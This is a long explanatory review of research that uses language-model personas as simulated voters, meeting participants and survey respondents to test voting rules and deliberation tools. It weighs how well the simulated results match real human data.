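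The evidence for a gap between Borda and Schulze on abortion is much weaker than the evidence for a gap between either of them and plurality. Borda scored below 0.01 in 35 of the 40 elections and Schulze did so in 30, but the 40 elections came from only ten electorates.

Every persona also had to look for common ground, so the hundred options were all attempts at compromise, and on every topic except abortion even a random pick scored about 0.01. Chooi and colleagues had tried three other ways of producing the statements, including one in which the personas first read what everyone else had written. They chose the method used here because it was simple, fitted their theory and gave a more interesting spread. The gaps between the rules could be much larger if the statements came from people who were not trying to compromise.

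The best evidence that the order of the rules holds beyond the simulated personas comes from real people's rankings. Chooi and colleagues ran the same rules on ballots from the Electoral Reform Society, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest, and on people's rankings of group statements drafted by the Habermas machine, an AI mediator. Borda again had the lowest critical epsilon of the four standard rules and plurality the highest. This time the rules used the full ballots, so veto by consumption was bound to score zero, and the test doesn't show whether twenty real voters would be enough.

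### Compromises written by a language model

A language model can also write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. Chooi and colleagues tried four versions of this. In one, the model was given only the topic. In the others, it was also given the twenty statements, the statements and the twenty voters' rankings of them, or descriptions of the twenty voters. On abortion with the mixed electorate, all four versions beat the Schulze rule, though the topic-only version did so only slightly.

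The researchers then ran the experiment with only conservative personas, and again with only progressive ones. These are the averages for abortion:

| Method | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
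| Model sees statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement from outside the ballot | 0.0700 | 0.2205 | 0.1360 |

A score of 0.2775 is very bad. It could mean, for example, that 70 per cent of the voters all prefer the same 58 per cent of the statements to the model's compromise. Three of the four drafting methods did worse with conservatives than a random statement did. (The last row of the table is the safer baseline. For a random pick from the ballot itself, the paper prints the same six averages for conservatives as for progressives, almost certainly a copying error.)

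Abortion was the worst case by far. Of the 24 averages (one for each of four methods on each of six topics), 20 got worse when the electorate changed from mixed to conservative, most by much less than on abortion. The other four improved.

The model's abortion compromises still worked for the equally one-sided progressive electorate, although Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble with any one-sided electorate because companies train their models to suit the general public. The makeup of the "mixed" electorate is part of the explanation, since 431 of the adult personas counted as progressive and only 255 as conservative. The statements on abortion that the model produces as neutral also seem to lie closer to what its progressive personas want. Veto by consumption avoided this problem because it relies entirely on the ballots, without a separate standard of neutrality.

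Real conservatives might not reject these compromises as firmly. Flattening would make the simulated conservatives more united than real ones, which would raise critical epsilon. This error is most harmful when the electorate is selected by ideology.

### One model in every role

A GPT model drafted the compromises, and GPT-5 mini both wrote the statements on the ballot and cast the votes. If GPT voters overrate the balanced prose that GPT models write, the experiment will show common ground whether or not any human would agree.

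Chooi and colleagues also asked the model to choose the best consensus statement from the twenty on the ballot, with no information about the voters. On abortion, its choices averaged 0.0038 (lower is better), compared with 0.0075 for Borda, which used the votes of twenty people on the same statements. When the researchers added those votes to the model's prompt, its average worsened to 0.0143. The model may have done well without the votes because the statements it would choose by default were already close to what the voters preferred, though perhaps a moderate statement on abortion is easy to recognise. On the other five topics, Borda did better than the model without votes.

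Using one model throughout weakens some conclusions more than others. It should favor the compromises that the model writes, but with the mixed electorate those compromises still lost to veto by consumption on every topic, so that result holds despite the bias. The paper's claim that a language model's sense of common ground fits well with the veto core is much weaker, because these trials tested it only with language models of the same family as voters.

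Giving each role to a different company's model would improve a repeat of the experiment, but using human voters would improve it more, even if a model still wrote the statements.

### Model voters beside human voters

Other researchers start from real votes and ask a model to reproduce them. An early example, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), used an experiment in which 180 students in Zurich divided 60,000 francs among 24 city projects. Deciding part of a public budget like this is called participatory budgeting. The students voted in four formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, sharing out ten points, and ranking a top five. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, then cast 180 votes each under the same instructions.

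The ballot format made little difference to the students' collective ranking of the 24 projects. Yang and colleagues compared the rankings from different formats using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. A researcher who tested ballot formats on LLaMA-2 would conclude that the format matters a great deal, although it hardly mattered for these students. Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that the τ between the old and new rankings was −0.2.

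Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because the prompt called it a university student. Yang and colleagues then gave each agent one student's survey answers about home district, favourite kinds of project and the importance of cost. GPT-4's agreement with the students' collective ranking rose from 0.39 to 0.54, but the agents followed their descriptions too closely. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, and the GPT-4 agents gave a larger share. In a trial of voting rules, this would make local blocs look more united than they are, and so exaggerate the need for a rule that protects them.

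The simulated votes also varied too little. Students approved anything from 2 to all 24 projects, while GPT-4's approvals clustered around a median of five. Raising the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made the votes more varied but no closer to the students' choices. Both models are obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but the sensitivity to list order persists. It was strong enough in GPT-5 mini that Chooi and colleagues redesigned their ballot.

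### Fair rules and unreliable ballots

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, asked whether some voting rules can withstand ballots as unreliable as these. Their main case is a real vote in the Swiss town of Aarau in 2023, in which each resident divided ten points among 33 projects. They gave six language models survey answers from 505 of the voters, covering demographics, politics and the kinds of project each person preferred, and the models voted on their behalf. They also simulated a survey vote on five hypothetical projects and American national elections with two options.

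Majumdar and colleagues compare a model's ballot with a human voter's by measuring the share of the human's preferences between pairs of options that also appear on the model's ballot. This share was 84.5 per cent in the American elections, 28 per cent in budgeting votes with five projects and 5.68 per cent in those with 33. In the budgeting votes, the collective results matched the human ones far more closely than the individual ballots did, but how closely depended on the voting rule.

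Participatory budgeting usually uses a greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. Phragmén's rule is similar, but it gives voters their money gradually and funds a project as soon as its supporters can afford it. Majumdar and colleagues report that under these two proportional rules, the winners chosen by artificial voters matched the human winners by 69.9 per cent on average, which was 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule.

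Equal shares tends to fund more projects than the greedy rule, and a longer list of winners is easier to match. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the most popular equal-shares winners, limited to the number the greedy rule had. The advantage shrank to 22.8 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that the models could get the town's winners right while getting individual residents wrong because cheap projects win under equal shares almost regardless of who votes. Matching the winners therefore need not mean that the models captured the town's preferences. Suppose 100 voters have 10,000 francs to spend, so each controls 100. A project that costs 500 francs needs only five supporters who haven't spent any of their shares, and artificial ballots can be wrong about nearly everyone and still supply five. In Aarau, when the researchers removed 80 per cent of the voters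 and added no artificial ones, equal shares still elected 84 per cent of the original winners.

The stability therefore comes largely from the rule. This is useful to a town that expects low turnout, but it means that a match between the simulated and human winners is poor evidence that the simulated voters are realistic. Random ballots would be a useful comparison, because any agreement with the human winners could not come from knowledge of the residents.

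The researchers also had the models stand in for residents likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in politics. Under equal shares, this brought the result closer to the full-turnout outcome than standing in for randomly chosen residents did. The difference was small, an average of 0.71 more projects correctly restored or removed.

### Voters who lie

In all these trials the voters are supposed to rank the options honestly, but real voters sometimes don't. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners and is not a dictatorship, then in some election a voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

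Borda's good showing as a protector of minorities depends on honesty. In the second small electorate, Y beats X by 29 points to 22. The eleven voters who prefer X can change that by pretending to hate Y. If eight of them submit the ranking X, Z, Y, then Y falls to 21 points and X wins. The same trick backfires under veto by consumption: the eight help to eat Y, the other side still eats X, and the winner is Z, which all eleven like least. (Veto by consumption is not immune to lying in general, since the theorem applies to it too.)

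*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated voters cast false ballots to get a better result. It uses 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which counts each option's pairwise majority wins. In each election, a language model casts one voter's ballot after receiving that voter's true ranking, everyone else's ballots and the tie-breaking rule. The voter has at most 120 possible ballots, so a program can try them all and list every false one that would help the voter. Such a ballot exists in half of the elections.

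The paper reports how an honest voter, a perfect strategist and a voter with a random ballot would score, but it has no results for language models. The random voter happens to cast a dishonest ballot that improves its result in 22 per cent of the elections where such a ballot exists, from 12.8 per cent under Borda to 29.9 per cent under instant runoff. A model that succeeded in 25 per cent of those elections would therefore do worse than chance under instant runoff but about twice as well as chance under Borda.

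Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also plan to vary the instructions, telling the model to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory. The results should help other researchers decide how to prompt their personas. However, even a model that was good at voting dishonestly would not show how often real voters do so, because real voters rarely know everyone else's ballot.

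### Simulated public meetings

Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, simulate public meetings at which residents comment on a plan for new bus routes. People who attend such meetings in America tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car than the general public. The simulation keeps the streets, the demand for travel and the planning software fixed and changes only who attends.

Cho and Wu created 64 personas, all played by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each meeting had eight personas, drawn in one of eight mixes, such as affluent seniors, car owners, people who depend on buses, and a representative sample. In each round, a planning agent proposed routes, the participants criticised and scored them, and the agent revised the plan. In half of the runs, plans also had to pass acceptance gates: an average score of at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20 per cent of travel demand unserved,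 and limits on how much worse off any social group could be than the average.

The mix of people had no statistically significant effect on the plan on either of two standard test networks. On the smaller network, which has 15 stops, the median passenger cost across the eight mixes ranged from 17.05 to 17.90 without gates and from 16.71 to 17.20 with them. On a network of 30 stops, the same gates rejected at least half of the plans from every mix, so an agency could not copy the thresholds from one city to another. Without discussion, the control method selected the same ready-made plan for every mix, so attendance made no difference.

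The lack of an observed effect could mean that the process is robust to who attends, or that the personas were too alike for attendance to matter. If an affluent senior and a bus-dependent worker raise the same objections, the plan will be the same whichever of them attends. With only ten meetings per mix, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

Cho and Wu say their aim is "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism", and most of their results fit that aim. Their finding about thresholds, for example, requires only that the simulated participants be plausible. But they also recommend a representative synthetic population as a safeguard for agencies that cannot get a balanced turnout. For that use the participants would have to be realistic, because the simulated bus riders would represent real riders who did not take part.

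### What the mathematics settles without the personas

Some of these conclusions would hold for any voters at all. Chooi and colleagues prove one about a simple procedure: collect a number of statements, pick a voter at random to strike out the one they like least, and repeat with new random voters until a single statement is left. If the number of statements is

(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))],

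where ln is the natural logarithm, then the survivor has a critical epsilon of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so a country needs no more statements than a town. No simulation can add to this guarantee or take anything away from it.

However, guaranteeing a critical epsilon of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent certainty takes about 10,800 statements and almost as many strikes. Much of this is unavoidable, because Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can work in every case with a sample smaller than some multiple of 1/ε². For example, if voters divide 51 to 49 between two equally common statements, the right answer depends on which side has the 51, and a sample of twenty gives little indication of which side that is.

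In the experiment, twenty statements and twenty voters were enough for nearly perfect scores because the personas' ballots showed so much common ground. The theory guarantees only that at least 1 per cent of statements have a critical epsilon of 0.01 or less. With the personas, the critical epsilon was below 0.01 for 58 per cent of the abortion statements and for more than 70 per cent of the statements on each of the other topics. A more divided public might need a much larger sample.

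The order of the other four rules follows partly from mathematics. The two electorates of twenty prove that plurality, instant runoff and Schulze can elect an option that a minority is entitled to block. How often they do so depends on the voters, and on this point the results from real ballots support those from simulated ones. Equal shares will fund a cheap project with a few committed supporters in any town, but the 69.9 per cent match in Aarau depends on that town's projects and on how the models represented its residents.

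Neither a proof nor a human trial supports the finding that the model's abortion compromises failed among conservatives. The finding is a good reason to test such a system on real conservatives before using it, but the size of the failure, 0.2775 against 0.0103, may be due as much to how GPT-5 mini simulates conservatives as to the compromises.

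## Whether results found on simulated people hold for real people

A finding about a procedure transfers if it holds for real people as well as the simulated people it was tested on. Researchers can check this by running the same procedure on both, and several groups have done so at least in part. Their simulations used very different amounts of information about each person. A model can predict a man's vote more easily from his own account of his views on abortion than from a list of his attributes, so success with such accounts is weak evidence about invented populations.

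### A rule for sharing money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used simulated players to design a rule for dividing a common fund, then had real players vote on it. In each round of their game, one player always receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 10 or fewer. All four decide how many of their coins to pay into the fund, which grows by 60 per cent before the rule divides it among them.

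The researchers took three existing rules as rivals. Suppose the rich player pays in 5 of 10 coins, while the others have 2 coins each and pay in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal amounts | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
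| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule is generous to the poorer players, but the rich player gets back only half of what they paid in. If the rich player stops paying, everyone has less to share. The designer of such a rule therefore has to predict how people will respond to it over several rounds, and Koster and colleagues built simulated players to make these predictions.

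Each of these players was a small neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, not a language model. It took in the four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, and estimated how likely a person was to contribute each possible number of coins next. The networks learned by imitating the recorded play of about 4,000 pilot participants. They had no language or opinions and could only play this game. Their votes followed a formula based on earnings relative to endowment. The more a player had earned under one rule than under another by this measure, the more likely it was to vote for the first. The researchers chose this formula because relative earnings had best predicted real votes in the pilot games.

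Another network then learned to divide the fund in a way that would win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among simulated players. Training took more than ten million simulated games, far more than anyone could run with people. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but returns almost nothing to players who pay in less than about half of their coins.

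Koster and colleagues then recruited 2,508 new people, who played for real money. They played ten rounds under the new rule and ten under one of the three rivals, then voted on which to play again. The table shows the percentage of the vote the new rule won, first among simulated players and then among real ones.

| Coins for each poorer player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
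|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 / 56.8 | 60.6 / 62.2 | 51.3 / 43.5 |
| 4 | 61.7 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 66.7 | 51.0 / 51.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 / 62.8 | 53.0 / 58.3 | 51.6 / 58.2 |
| 8 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 52.3 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 51.1 |
| 10 | 67.5 / 70.7 | 52.1 / 59.8 | 51.9 / 64.5 |

The new rule won all fifteen simulated contests and fourteen of the real ones, although two of the fourteen were nearly ties. The simulation also put the three rivals in the right order of strength. It did badly in the last column, where it predicted the same narrow win whatever the inequality. The real vote ranged from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent, much more than chance would produce with over 300 votes in each contest. A designer relying on the simulation would have known that the liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest to beat, but not that the new rule's advantage over it disappears in the most unequal groups. (The paper combines the two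 most unequal conditions, in which the new rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote, and reports no reliable difference from an even split.)

Koster and colleagues also tested whether imitating human players had improved their rule. They trained a second rule on "rational" players, which used no human data and adjusted their contributions to earn as much as possible. These players voted by the same formula as the imitators, so the two simulated populations differed only in how they contributed. The second rule gave most of the fund to the poorer players, who hold three of the four votes. When 736 real people tried both rules, 57 per cent preferred the one trained on the imitators. Under the second rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. In groups with equal endowments, the two rules were about equally popular, so the rational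 players were an adequate simulation only for those groups.

The voters were new, but the simulation had been fitted to the behaviour of people recruited through the same kind of website who played the same game, sometimes under earlier versions of the same rule. There is no comparable record of behaviour for an invented nurse played by a language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a simulation fitted closely to human behaviour can help to design a procedure, but much weaker evidence that personas built from descriptions can.

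### The simulated vote in the Habermas machine

The Habermas machine uses a simulated vote as one step in a procedure for small groups of real people. Each member first writes an opinion on a political question. According to Chooi and colleagues, a language model then drafts 16 possible group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine picks a winner by applying the Schulze rule to the predicted rankings. It produces four winners this way, then applies the Schulze rule again to the members' own rankings of those four. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers members' preferences where other systems ask for them. Because each winner comes from 16 drafts, the predictions let members read 4 statements instead of 64.

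The members then criticise the winning statement, the machine writes revised versions, and the members vote again (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*). *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members also often moved towards a shared position.

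This is strong evidence for the machine as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the simulated vote contributes. People may have preferred the statements because the drafting model writes well. To measure the vote's contribution, a researcher could ask real groups whether they prefer the statement that won the simulated vote or one picked at random from the same 16 drafts.

Choosing the statement with the highest predicted rating favors statements whose ratings are overestimated. Suppose the Habermas machine chooses among 16 equally good drafts, and the model's estimate of how much a group will like each one has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. The draft with the highest estimate will then look, on average, about 0.9 points better than it is. A simulated trial that scored procedures with the same estimates would inflate the Habermas machine's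 score by that amount relative to a procedure that did not use them.

In the machine itself such errors do limited damage, because the members have the last word. If a predicted ranking is badly wrong, the group gets a weaker set of four statements but can still reject the worst of them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system without this protection. AI representatives both propose the candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze rule picks the consensus statement from the representatives' rankings. A systematic error in how the representatives rank can therefore decide the result. (Chooi and colleagues' objection that the Schulze rule lets a majority override a minority applies to both systems.)

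The Habermas machine's predictions also start from each member's own written opinion on the question and come from a model trained on earlier participants' rankings, two advantages that a simulated population of invented people lacks.

### Predicted ratings in generative social choice

For groups that may not want a single compromise, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) look for a short list of statements that together represent a population's views in proportion in *Generative Social Choice*. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The result is unfair by their standard if 20 people all rate the statement they were given below a certain level, but would all rate some other statement at or above that level.

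They prove that their procedure meets this standard if a language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can always write the statement that a given set of participants would like best. They then measure how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, does both.

One hundred Americans described their views on abortion at length and rated five example statements from 0 to 6, explaining each rating. GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of one statement from that person's written answers and other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. A model could also have scored well on this by predicting higher ratings for generally popular statements, so Fish and colleagues separately compared different people's ratings of the same statement. GPT-4o still ordered 83.3 per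 cent of those pairs correctly.

The model already had detailed information about these people's views when it made these predictions. The predictions also concern only the example statements, as the 100 participants never saw the statements the procedure later wrote. Fish and colleagues report that participants would prefer a statement by the model to one by another participant 74.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o predicted these preferences too.

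Real people judged only the procedure's final list of five statements. A new sample of 100 Americans rated these alongside five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original participants' answers. For each list, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating.

| Real people's ratings of their assigned statement | Full procedure | Single prompt |
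|---|---|---|
| Captures my view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Captures my view less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The new sample confirms that the list represents people well. However, the single prompt did nearly as well without using predicted ratings, and a gap of six people is small in a sample of 100. The trial therefore doesn't establish how much the predictions contributed. A trial on a topic where a single prompt fails badly would be more informative.

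Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, show how prediction errors weaken the fairness guarantee. Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than β and the model makes no mistakes in writing statements. The procedure can then underrate the statement a group wants by β and overrate the one the group gets by β, so the group may end up as much as 2β worse off. They prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss. On Fish and colleagues' scale, an error of one point would allow a group to get a statement that captures their view "very well" when another would capture it "exceptionally". An average error of 0.93 doesn't justify even that guarantee, because β has to cover the largest error.

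Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's procedure does better in practice than in the worst case, but it is still sensitive to errors. They ran it on 100 artificial populations whose preferences they knew exactly. With perfect answers from the model, no group in any population had a valid complaint. With moderate errors in both predicting ratings and writing statements, some group had a valid complaint in 45 of the populations, and with larger errors, in all 100.

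The researchers then applied the procedure to patients' reviews of medicines and to suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They could not ask the original writers to rate the results, so GPT-4o rated them instead. They used a different prompt for the ratings than the procedure itself uses, to avoid favouring it. The procedure beat four alternatives on these ratings, generally by 10 to 40 per cent.

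The researchers also checked both prompts against real votes. Bowling Green's residents had voted on each other's suggestions through Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, and 51 of them had cast enough votes for the test. For each resident, the researchers compared the model's average score for five suggestions the person had upvoted with its average for five the person had downvoted. With both prompts, the upvoted suggestions had the higher average for 43 of the 51 residents, or 84 per cent. This is an easier test than predicting a single vote, because averaging over five suggestions hides individual mistakes.

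Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia consider the two prompts relatively independent, because the sizes of these gaps have a correlation of only 0.13 across residents. But each prompt failed on eight people, and both failed on the same four. If the failures were independent, both prompts would fail on only one or two of the same people on average. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that one prompt is an imperfect check on another when the same model answers both. In this study, as in Fish and colleagues', every prediction about a person used text that person had written.

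### Standing in for absent people

Simulated people could also replace participants who miss a meeting. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried this with records of British groups that had used the Habermas machine. In their version of the procedure, members write opinions and then critique a draft statement, which the machine revises. The researchers simulated only the critiques, using language models trained on 1,828 participants and tested on 462 others. They gave the models each person's real opinion on the question.

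Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative need not write what the person would have written, as long as the group reaches an equally good outcome from that person's point of view. For example, two critiques with the same content should have the same effect even if their wording differs. But matching people closely at each step may still not be enough, since small errors can grow as a procedure continues. They therefore define a good representative by comparing the outcome the procedure reaches with the person to the outcome it reaches with the representative.

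The trained models did well by this standard. When their critiques replaced one person's, or even the whole group's, the revised statements scored about as high as those based on the real critiques. Untrained models did clearly worse. As a second measure, a large language model compared each new statement with the original one. Replacing a single critique made little difference here, whichever model wrote the substitute. Even the weakest model came within 13 per cent of the best possible score when it replaced one critique, and within 30 per cent when it replaced them all. The researchers think this is because the machine tends to ignore a critique that is out of line with the rest, so a poor substitute for one person can seem adequate.

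Simulated people who stand in well for real ones under a procedure that ignores outliers could fail under one that gives every member a veto, so a fair comparison of the two procedures would have to check the simulated people under both. Jarrett and colleagues' formal definition covers a whole class of procedures and counts the worst mismatch among them, but their experiment uses only one procedure.

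The test also didn't have people judge the revised statements. One model estimated how much each member would agree with the revised statement, and another judged which statement was better. Jarrett and colleagues say that future work would benefit from human validation, and that anyone who uses such simulations to improve a task must evaluate the task itself with real people. The model standing in for an absent member was also given that member's opinion. In one example, a real participant repeats an earlier point about wealthy people leaving the country to avoid a tax, and the larger trained model makes the same point, which it may have taken from the opinion it was given.

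Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, used language models to predict missing votes. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, fine-tuned the models on some of the choices and had them predict others. The models predicted choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always support the proposals of the candidate who matches their declared political orientation. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the full group's preferences than the sample alone.

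That second comparison is the right one for a vote with low turnout, where the practical alternative is to count only those who voted. It doesn't show that the models could replace the sample, because the models learned from real choices on the same list of policies. A better estimate of the group's overall preferences also doesn't guarantee a better result under every voting rule, since some rules depend on how individual voters combine their choices.

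### Predicting differences between conditions

The most encouraging evidence for simulations without such data comes from survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers typically divide a sample at random, show each part different material, such as two versions of a political message, and compare the average answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The effects in its simulated answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in the model's training data.

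Comparing procedures is more like predicting the effects of an experiment than predicting opinions. A researcher can show some people the statement chosen by procedure A and others the statement chosen by procedure B, and compare how many accept each. Errors that shift both groups' answers by the same amount cancel out. Suppose an argument raises real support for a policy from 40 to 46 per cent, and simulated support from 60 to 65. The simulation overestimates support by about 20 points but underestimates the argument's effect by only one point.

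Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still contain errors that matter for a particular choice. The correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the real size. A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. In Koster and colleagues' fifteen contests, simulated and real vote shares correlate at about 0.7, although the simulation could not distinguish among the five contests against the strongest rival. Someone choosing between two good procedures is likely to face a similarly close contest.

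Simulations can also show differences that don't exist, as they did in the replications that Hullman and colleagues cite. One procedure may do better than another in a simulation even if real people find both equally acceptable.

Survey experiments also measure average responses, so Hewitt and colleagues' result supports using simulated people to judge a finished statement more than it supports using them as voters. A minority's power to block an option depends on which voters agree with one another, and a model can predict the average effect of a message without correctly predicting who agrees with whom. Predicting the outcome of a discussion is a further step, and Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, finds that groups of language models behave differently from human groups in discussions.

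Sometimes whether a result holds for real people depends on a single fact that researchers can test separately. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) studies rules for selecting arguments in a deliberative poll, using simulated voters that endorse a submission when its wording resembles a text stating their position. Submissions that gave no reasons received 1.45 endorsements, compared with 10.94 for the others. The paper acknowledges that its main result depends on this gap, which comes from how the simulated voters match words and not from the rule being tested. If real people endorsed submissions without reasons just as readily, the rule's advantage would disappear. A small survey that showed people both kinds of submission and counted their endorsements could settle this without repeating the whole trial.

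## Simulated answers compared with opinion surveys

The most common way to check simulated people is to give them a survey that real people have already answered. This tests the ballots before any procedure uses them, and a fault in the ballots can affect every procedure that takes them as input. Researchers who report close matches have mostly compared national averages on familiar political questions. The reported failures concern particular groups, the spread of answers, and less familiar questions.

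### GPT-3 and algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues (2023), at Brigham Young University, did the founding work with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. People usually spoke of bias in such a model as a single tilt that its developers should remove. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model has many biases, and that the right description of a person can bring out the ones that belong to people of that kind. They defined "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those within a range of human groups, and proposed four criteria for it:

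- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out from the answers what sort of person the description was about.
- The answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do.

They set no pass mark for any of these criteria and asked instead for repeated evidence from different surveys and groups. The last criterion matters most for a preference profile, because a voting rule uses only the rankings, so how human the prose sounds makes no difference.

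The people whose writing fills the internet are not a cross-section of American voters, so Argyle and colleagues took their descriptions from real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). If B stands for a person's background and V for a vote, the simulated result is

P(V) = sum over all backgrounds of P(V given B) × P(B).

The survey provides P(B), the mix of people, and the model provides only P(V given B), how people of each kind vote. This corrects for a shortage of some groups in the training text, such as elderly churchgoers, but not for errors in the model's estimates of how those groups vote.

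One of their tests used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 wrote lists simulating the same people's answers, and 2,873 judges read a mix of both. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

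For another test, GPT-3 received each ANES respondent's background and completed a sentence about which presidential candidate the person had voted for.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Correlation across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, meaning that it treats each yes-or-no vote as a sign of an underlying continuous leaning. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it contained nothing about the 2020 result. The model still ranked people well by their leaning that year, though its estimate of the overall vote share was off by six percentage points.

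These correlations are less impressive because the descriptions included each person's party and ideology. Simply predicting that every Democrat would vote for the Democrat and every Republican for the Republican would also have done well. Pure independents, whose votes can't be predicted this way, were the only group GPT-3 matched poorly.

Argyle and colleagues' most demanding test covered twelve questions from the 2016 survey. They gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to eleven of the questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of questions was related, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). The values calculated with GPT-3's answers differed from the human values by 0.026 on average. However, each of these pairs combined a simulated answer with a real one. In a preference profile all the answers are simulated,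 and Kumagae and Kaneko found a large gap between simulated and real respondents in such profiles.

Argyle and colleagues thought researchers could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human respondents, but only after someone had shown that the model was faithful on the topic being studied.

### The same survey with ChatGPT

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) also used the ANES, with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave the model the backgrounds of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020 and had it answer as each respondent thirty times. The model rated sixteen groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

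Every simulated national average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient test, and the groups came out in much the same order of popularity. But the simulated ratings varied far less than human ratings, especially for racial and religious groups. When Bisbee and colleagues separated respondents by party, the averages were also off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were similarly too extreme, most of all Black Republicans. The simulated population was more hostile than the real one, but this didn't show in the national averages because the two parties' errors partly cancelled.

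In one of their calculations, a researcher wants a 99 per cent chance of detecting growth since 2012 in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. ChatGPT overstated the growth (12.5 points against 7.8) and understated how much people vary (a standard deviation of 16.1 against 31.4). Its answers imply that 33 respondents would be enough, but the human figures show that about 300 are needed. A trial comparing two voting procedures would probably be much too small to tell them apart if its size were based on simulated answers.

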